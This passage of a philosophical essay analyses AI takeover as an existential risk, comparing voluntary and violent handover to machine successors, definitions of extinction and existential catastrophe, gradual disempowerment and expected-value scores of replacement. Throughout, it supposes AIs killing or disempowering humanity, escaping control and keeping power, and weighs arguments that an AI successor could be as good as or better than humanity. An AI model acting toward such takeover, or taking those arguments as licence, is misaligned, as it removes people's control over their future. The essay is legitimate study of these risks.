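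The two planets end up the same, so anyone who judges only the final result must call both successions equally good. Someone who adds up well-being along the way might even prefer the virus. Humans would live roughly 350 billion years in total during the slow decline. If the virus made room for an extra 350 million equally happy machines throughout those thousand years, total well-being would be the same in both cases, and with any more machines it would be higher with the virus. Hendrycks's warning is therefore not far-fetched. Shiller avoids this result because his principle applies only when we would have to sacrifice little.

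| Objection | Violent takeover | Voluntary handover |
|---|---|---|
| People die early | Applies to everyone alive | Doesn't apply |
| People lose their homes and power against their will | Applies | Doesn't apply if everyone freely agrees |
| Nobody can check the successor first | Applies | Weaker, but remains |
| Humanity comes to an end | Applies | Applies |

A slow handover gives people time to watch the machines and change their minds, but this helps only while people can still stop the machines. They might lose that ability centuries before the last human dies. Even a chosen end to humanity would be a loss to anyone who values our species for its own sake. When the speakers of a language choose to raise their children in another, they may harm nobody, but many people are still sorry when the last speaker dies. Whether such a loss could outweigh the machines' happiness depends on how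 much loyalty we owe our own kind, and that question remains even if the handover is peaceful.

Consent is the hardest condition to meet. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a man at a big AI lab who expects an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule over us all. He told her that he didn't prefer this outcome but saw no other option. If people agree to a handover because they think they can't prevent it, their agreement doesn't count for much as consent. So Sutton's requirement that the change be voluntary is hard to meet among people who believe his prediction.

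The agreement would also have to be unanimous, and stay unanimous for a thousand years. Suppose one person in a thousand refuses, and these eight million people and their descendants have three children per couple. Their numbers would grow by half in each generation and reach eight billion in about 500 years. Hanson's argument from competition applies to families as well as colonists, because a few who want to carry on are enough. If everyone remained free to choose, the machines might end up with most of the power, but humanity would probably not die out. To complete the replacement, somebody would have to stop the dissenters from having children, and the handover would no longer be voluntary.

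## How definitions of existential risk classify AI takeover

Suppose an AI kills every human and then builds a civilisation that lasts for billions of years. Our species would be extinct, but if the AI's civilisation spread visibly, the takeover would not count as a Great Filter. It is harder to say whether the takeover would be an existential catastrophe, because philosophers define that term in several ways and most avoid tying it to *Homo sapiens*.

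### Whose potential?

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically ...". *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field, calls this perhaps the most canonical definition. An AI built on Earth is intelligent and originated on Earth, so if it also counts as life, it could kill every human without annihilating Earth-originating intelligent life. It may still curtail that life's potential, depending on what it does next. Filling the galaxy with paperclips would curtail it drastically, but filling the galaxy with rich and happy lives might not.

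Bostrom's own list of dangers shows how awkwardly the case fits. He sorts existential risks into four kinds:

- *Bangs*, in which intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly.
- *Crunches*, in which people survive but never develop into something greater.
- *Shrieks*, in which they do, but achieve only a sliver of what was possible and desirable.
- *Whimpers*, in which an advanced civilisation gradually loses whatever we value.

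Bostrom lists a superintelligence with faulty goals twice, as a bang and as a shriek. In his example of the bang, someone asks an AI to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. But the calculating device is itself intelligent and comes from Earth, so the example doesn't strictly fit his definition of a bang.

Bostrom reworded the definition in a 2013 paper, which *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes. It now refers to the risk of "premature extinction", or of the "permanent and drastic destruction" of intelligent life's "potential for desirable future development". "Premature" excludes extinction when the universe runs down, and "desirable" makes explicit that growth alone is not enough. Bostrom says he refers to intelligent life rather than our species because the biological concept of a species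 may not track anything we have reason to value. His examples are of people who evolve, or modify themselves, until they no longer count as human, which can happen without anyone dying. But the same wording also covers an AI that killed its makers, and it does not distinguish between these two kinds of successor.

Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020), "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", sounds narrower, but he includes in "humanity" any "new kinds of moral agents" we give rise to. He focuses on humans because we are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons and can look at the world and decide to do what is best. Intelligence alone therefore wouldn't make an AI part of humanity in Ord's sense. Barnett's conscious AIs that enjoy making paperclips would be intelligent life from Earth, but they wouldn't qualify if they didn't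 respond to moral reasons. In that case, their takeover would destroy humanity's potential even though they enjoyed what they were doing.

A new species that evolved on Earth after our extinction would also be intelligent life from Earth. *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Bostrom as saying in 2009 that the fate of such a species would not strictly be part of the future of humanity, and therefore refers to humanity "or its descendants". If we died out and the descendants of raccoons settled the Galaxy 50 million years later, our extinction would not have been a filter in Hanson's sense, but it would still have been an existential catastrophe.

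### Three kinds of extinction

The word "extinction" has the same trouble. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, separates three meanings:

- *Terminal extinction*: our species dies out forever.
- *Final extinction*: our species dies out forever and leaves no successors.
- *Normative extinction*: we leave successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

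In Torres's terms, human extinction that leaves no successor is final extinction. If an AI kills us and continues to exist, the extinction is terminal but not final, because the AI is itself a successor. If that AI only makes paperclips, Torres also counts the result as normative extinction.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers a definition that includes one such requirement: the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". She finds it useful but too narrow, because it leaves out disasters that don't involve extinction, such as a permanent totalitarian regime under which most people live badly. The definition also has strange implications for AI. The table applies each definition to three civilisations that an AI might build after killing everyone.

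| Definition | Unconscious paperclip makers | Conscious but miserable AIs | Happy AIs that respond to moral reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Final extinction | No | No | No |
| Normative extinction | Yes | Depends on what successors ought to have | No |
| Bostrom's existential catastrophe | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ord's existential catastrophe | Yes | Yes | No |
| End of intelligent, sentient life | Yes | No | No |

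The answers for terminal and final extinction don't depend on what the AIs are like. People who disagree about whether "human extinction" has happened in these cases disagree about what "human" means, and no discovery about the AIs' inner lives would settle that. The answers under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions do depend on the AIs' worth. The meaning of "humanity" matters to Ord's definition mainly in the last column, where taking it to mean *Homo sapiens* would make the answer yes.

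Greaves points out that even sentience may be the wrong requirement, since an AI that felt nothing could still go on to create happy beings. So she also considers defining an existential catastrophe as the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. But nobody could apply this definition at the time. A survivor on a space station, watching the AI's machines spread over the Earth, couldn't know whether they would make paperclips or happy people a million years later. If we use *expected* value instead, the survivor can call the takeover an existential catastrophe immediately, and the label stays correct even if everything turns out well.

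Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt have proposed the term "existential eucatastrophe" for an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. By a purely impartial measure, a takeover in which AI murdered eight billion people could qualify, if the AI's civilisation were much better than ours would have been.

Torres thinks definitions like these reveal what their users care about. Many people who warn of extinction from AI belong to overlapping movements that include transhumanism, which aims to transform human nature through technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Torres believes they worry only about final and normative extinction, and would not see the end of our species as a great loss if the right successors remained. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), Torres adds that two people who agree that "human extinction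 should be avoided" may want opposite things.

The warning about superficial agreement is a good one, as Shiller's case for stepping aside shows. But a definition is poor evidence about motives. Bostrom's leaves out a world war from which humanity would recover, and nobody needs to be indifferent to world wars to use it. Someone can define existential catastrophe by the whole future and still think that killing everyone alive would be among the worst crimes imaginable. (Bostrom did once call the disasters of history "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole, which makes the suspicion easier to understand.)

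### Which civilisation continues

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill thinks it is a mistake to bundle AI takeover with other extinction risks. An AI might take over without killing everybody. AIs that took over could also continue civilisation for billions of years, whereas a pandemic that killed everyone would end it unless another species later evolved to rebuild it. How good the AIs' civilisation would be is an open question. The risk therefore concerns which civilisation continues and under whose values, so MacAskill discusses takeover alongside the danger of *value lock-in*, in which one set of values becomes permanently dominant, as it might under a world dictatorship.

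This comparison is right about the pandemic and raises the proper question about the AI, but it doesn't follow that takeover is much less bad than the pandemic. If the AI's values are worthless, a civilisation that continues for billions of years is worth as little as one that stopped. The comparison also assumes that the AI outlives its makers, but it may not if it takes over by accident or before it can maintain its own power stations.

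In *Better Futures*, a later series of essays, MacAskill separates *surviving*, which means avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from *flourishing*, which is about how good the future is if we survive. He has become more concerned with flourishing. He gives the example of a civilisation that has an 80% chance of surviving but would then achieve only 10% of the value it could. Removing all the risk to survival would add 2 points out of a possible 100, because the extra 20% of futures would also achieve only 10% of their potential value. Making the surviving futures as good as possible instead would add 72 points, 36 times as much.

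An AI takeover can count as either a failure to survive or survival with less flourishing. If failure to survive means a near-total loss of value, it includes a takeover by an AI that makes only paperclips, even though its factories may run forever. A takeover by an AI whose civilisation achieves half of what ours could have achieved counts as survival with less flourishing. *Better Futures* also discusses human extinction and AI takeover together in an essay on which events have lasting effects. This grouping is reasonable because either would be very hard to undo, but readers can't infer from it whether MacAskill thinks the two are equally bad.

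### A takeover that kills nobody

People could also lose everything but their lives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this might happen without any AI planning it. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. A company needs workers and customers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to make and pass on its songs and beliefs. If AIs can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions that replace people will tend to outcompete those that don't. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to give them what they want. Governments funded by oil revenue are a partial precedent, because they depend less on taxing their citizens.

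The trends can reinforce one another. Companies run by AIs could use their wealth to influence laws, and a government that relied on those companies for revenue and security would find it hard to refuse them. People might remain alive, fed and entertained but have no say over the future.

People could probably protect their interests for a while, since they own the companies and have the votes, and could use AI advisers and pass laws to keep humans in charge. But property and votes have force only because courts, police and armies uphold them, and those institutions would also no longer need people. It therefore seems plausible that people would lose their influence. It is much harder to show that the loss would be permanent, as an existential catastrophe must be. If people had even a one in a thousand chance of regaining their influence in any given year, they would probably do so within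 about 700 years, and the chance that they would still be powerless after 10,000 years would be about one in 22,000. For the loss to be permanent, something must keep preventing people from regaining influence, as a superintelligence that wanted to stay in power might.

If humans survive an AI takeover but permanently lose control, none of Torres's kinds of extinction has occurred. The takeover need not be a Great Filter either, because an economy run by machines could spread to the stars as visibly as any other. But unless the machines count as humanity's heirs, the takeover would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity's potential would be gone.

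In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish four outcomes: extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, a loss of *autonomy*, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, and a loss of *control*, in which AIs hold political power but may leave people fairly free in their private lives. They count loss of autonomy as an existential risk, but not loss of control alone. By that standard, people who could choose their own friends, work and religion under permanent AI government would have survived, but by Ord's they might well have lost almost everything, because AIs would decide what became of the Galaxy.

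The case also complicates a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Torres (2025) retells in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*. Parfit asks us to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most people see the greatest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thinks the difference between 99% and 100% is far greater, since only the death of the last survivors destroys the whole future. This is plausible for nuclear war, but with AI the number of deaths is a very poor measure of how much of the future is lost. The future can be lost before anyone dies, if people permanently lose control of it, and it can survive the death of the last human, if a worthy successor remains.

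### Putting numbers on the loss

A rough score makes these disagreements easier to compare. Let a good human future be worth 100 and an empty one 0. Suppose that an AI which replaced us would have a 30% chance of building a civilisation worth 50, and would otherwise build one worth nothing. The expected value of its future is

$$0.3\times 50 + 0.7\times 0 = 15,$$

so replacement is an expected loss of 85, compared with 100 for sterile extinction. The numbers are invented, but they show what a defender of replacement has to establish. Even a decent chance of a fairly good successor makes little difference, because we lose most of the value in the likely bad cases and half of it in the good ones.

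The score doesn't subtract anything separately for the killing. If we add up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, that subtraction would be tiny. Torres cites Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth over the next ten million years. If all those lives were about equally good, the deaths of eight billion people would lower the score by less than 0.002 of the 100 points. Anyone who finds that figure monstrous has a reason to doubt that ethics is only about adding up well-being.

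A successor's civilisation could also be worse than no civilisation. Suppose the AI creates vast numbers of suffering workers in 10% of all cases, taken from the 70% previously valued at zero. If such a future is worth −100, the expected value of replacement falls from 15 to 5, and the loss rises to 95. At −150, replacement is exactly as bad as sterile extinction, and below that it is worse. Greaves notes that some ethical views give much more weight to reducing suffering than to increasing happiness. On such a view, even a smaller chance of a miserable successor would make an empty planet the better outcome. But the same view should also lower the value assigned to the human future, which could contain much suffering too.

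That future may not deserve a score of 100. Barnett's doubts about what most people would do with an obedient AI, if correct, would be a reason to score it lower. If people who kept control would probably build a civilisation worth only 60, sterile extinction would lose 60 points and replacement 45. If they would build one worth less than 15, replacement would be no loss by this measure.

The empty future might not stay empty, either. Suppose that another civilisation would eventually settle the space that a dead Earth left free, and would make it worth 20. Sterile extinction then loses only 80 points. A successor that spread through the same space would keep the others out, so replacement would still lose 85 and would be the worse of the two. Whether this matters depends on how common other civilisations are, and the uncertainty is so great that it could easily be irrelevant. (Definitions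 that concern only humanity and its descendants would ignore the neighbours altogether.)

The result is different if only people alive now count. *Equivalence views*, in Torres's terms, hold that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. *Further-loss views* also count what else would be lost, such as future happiness, art and unfinished science. Torres leans towards an equivalence view, and argues that eight billion murders would be terrible enough without counting future people. To score outcomes on such a view, let 100 mean that everyone now alive lives out a good life, and 0 that everyone dies at once. An AI that kills everyone then lowers the score from 100 to 0, whether it goes on to build a flourishing civilization or shuts down.

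| Assumption | Loss from replacement | Loss from sterile extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of a successor worth 50, otherwise 0 | 85 | 100 |
| The same, with a 10% chance of a future worth −100 | 95 | 100 |
| The same, with a 10% chance of a future worth −200 | 105 | 100 |
| Human future worth only 60 | 45 | 60 |
| Others would settle the empty space, worth 20 | 85 | 80 |
| Only people alive now count (different scale) | 100 | 100 |

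The loss from gradual disempowerment differs greatly between the two scales. If the machines' civilisation has the same expected value of 15, and value depends on how much energy a civilisation can use, people who kept all the sunlight that reaches Earth would add almost nothing to the total, so the loss would still be about 85. For people alive now, the loss may be close to 0, since many could live long and comfortable lives before their influence disappeared. Someone who counts only those people has a strong reason to prevent a massacre but a fairly weak one to prevent a two-century decline.

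Counting only people alive now doesn't always favour caution. Bostrom argued in 2002 that if a good future must include as many as possible of the people now living, even a smooth transition to an advanced civilisation in eighty years would be a major existential disaster, because nearly all of them would be dead by then. He left open whether to define a good future that way. Suppose AI medicine could give people another thousand years of life instead of another 40. People who cared only about their expected years of life should then accept up to a 96% chance that the AI kills them at once.

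### Which risks get added together

The choice of label affects what the commonly quoted risk totals include. Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, and the chance of one from unaligned AI at one in ten, so AI accounts for about 60% of his total. Much of that share may consist of outcomes in which some intelligence survives, whether or not people do. Readers therefore can't use his total as the probability of sterile extinction or of human extinction.

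Estimates of existential catastrophe are easily mistaken for estimates of human extinction. Torres writes that estimates of the probability of human extinction this century range from roughly 16% to 30%, and cites Ord for them, but Ord's one in six is for existential catastrophe. Bostrom's 2002 estimate could be misread in the same way. He thought it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25%, but he included crunches, shrieks and whimpers as well as bangs.

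Adding the probabilities together also treats every outcome as equally bad. With the scores above, a 10% chance of replacement is an expected loss of 8.5 points, and a 1% chance of a pandemic that leaves nobody is a loss of 1. Together they come to 9.5, fairly close to the 11 we get by treating both as total losses. Weighting the outcomes by how bad they are would matter much more to someone who expected a good successor. If the AI's future had an expected value of 80, the 10% chance of replacement would be an expected loss of only 2 points.

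### What surveys measure

Surveys of "extinction risk" from AI also cover different outcomes. In a 2023 survey led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, the typical AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". News reports often shorten this to a 5% chance of extinction, but a respondent could have meant a future in which everyone lives comfortably under machine rule.

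A forecasting tournament run by Ezra Karger and colleagues used a much stricter definition, counting extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. The median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster", a person with an unusually good record of predictions, put it at 0.38%. *Extinction of the human species* points out that killing nearly everyone would be hard because people live in so many different environments. We should therefore expect a lower probability for literal extinction than for disempowerment.

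Suppose a respondent gives a 6% chance of permanent disempowerment without mass death, a 3% chance that an AI kills everyone and survives, and a 1% chance that everyone dies along with the AI. She should answer 10% to the AI Impacts question, 4% to the tournament's, and 1% to a question about final extinction in Torres's sense. Her answers differ only because the questions cover different outcomes. None of them depends on her opinion of the successor, so we can't tell from them whether she thinks the 3% outcome would be an existential catastrophe.

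Public statements can also be vague about whose extinction they mean. In May 2023, the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Some signatories may have feared for our species and others for whatever might come after it. This vagueness is confusing, but it lets people support the same safeguards for different reasons. In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a commenter suggested that a broader coalition would work to prevent extinction than to improve the distant future. This makes extinction easier to prevent, but it also means fewer people work on improving values. MacAskill agreed, and pointed to how much the United States alone would be willing to pay to avoid extinction.

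### Which priorities follow

In the first row of the table, cutting the risk of replacement by one percentage point is worth 0.85 points, and cutting the risk of sterile extinction by the same amount is worth 1 point. A difference of 15% should rarely decide which project to fund, since nobody knows the cost of reducing either risk that precisely. MacAskill's distinction is therefore a weak reason to move money from AI to pandemics, unless one thinks that AIs would make good successors. A commenter in a related *Discussion Thread* thought that much work on AI risk can both prevent extinction and improve the future.

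The distinction does reveal a kind of project that has no counterpart for pandemics, which is to make an AI that escapes our control a better successor. Suppose the chance of replacement is 10%. Raising the probability of a successor worth 50 from 30% to 40% would add

$$0.1\times0.1\times50=0.5$$

points, as much as lowering the chance of replacement from 10% to about 9.4%. Someone who counts only people alive now, or only *Homo sapiens*, would get nothing from this project and should object to paying for it. The project might also backfire. If developers came to believe that their AI would make a good heir, they might take less care to keep it under control, and an increase of 0.6 percentage points in the chance of a takeover would cancel the whole gain.

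Safeguards against killing are also poor protection against disempowerment. Better vaccines and secure laboratories would make it harder for an AI to kill everyone with a virus, and a distant refuge might preserve some people from a war. None of these would help people whose government no longer needed them. They would need laws and institutions that keep humans in important decisions even when AIs are cheaper, and they would have to secure these while they still had enough influence to do so. A government that set its priorities by the tournament's definition of extinction would have no reason to spend anything on this, because people could be disempowered while the population stayed at eight billion.
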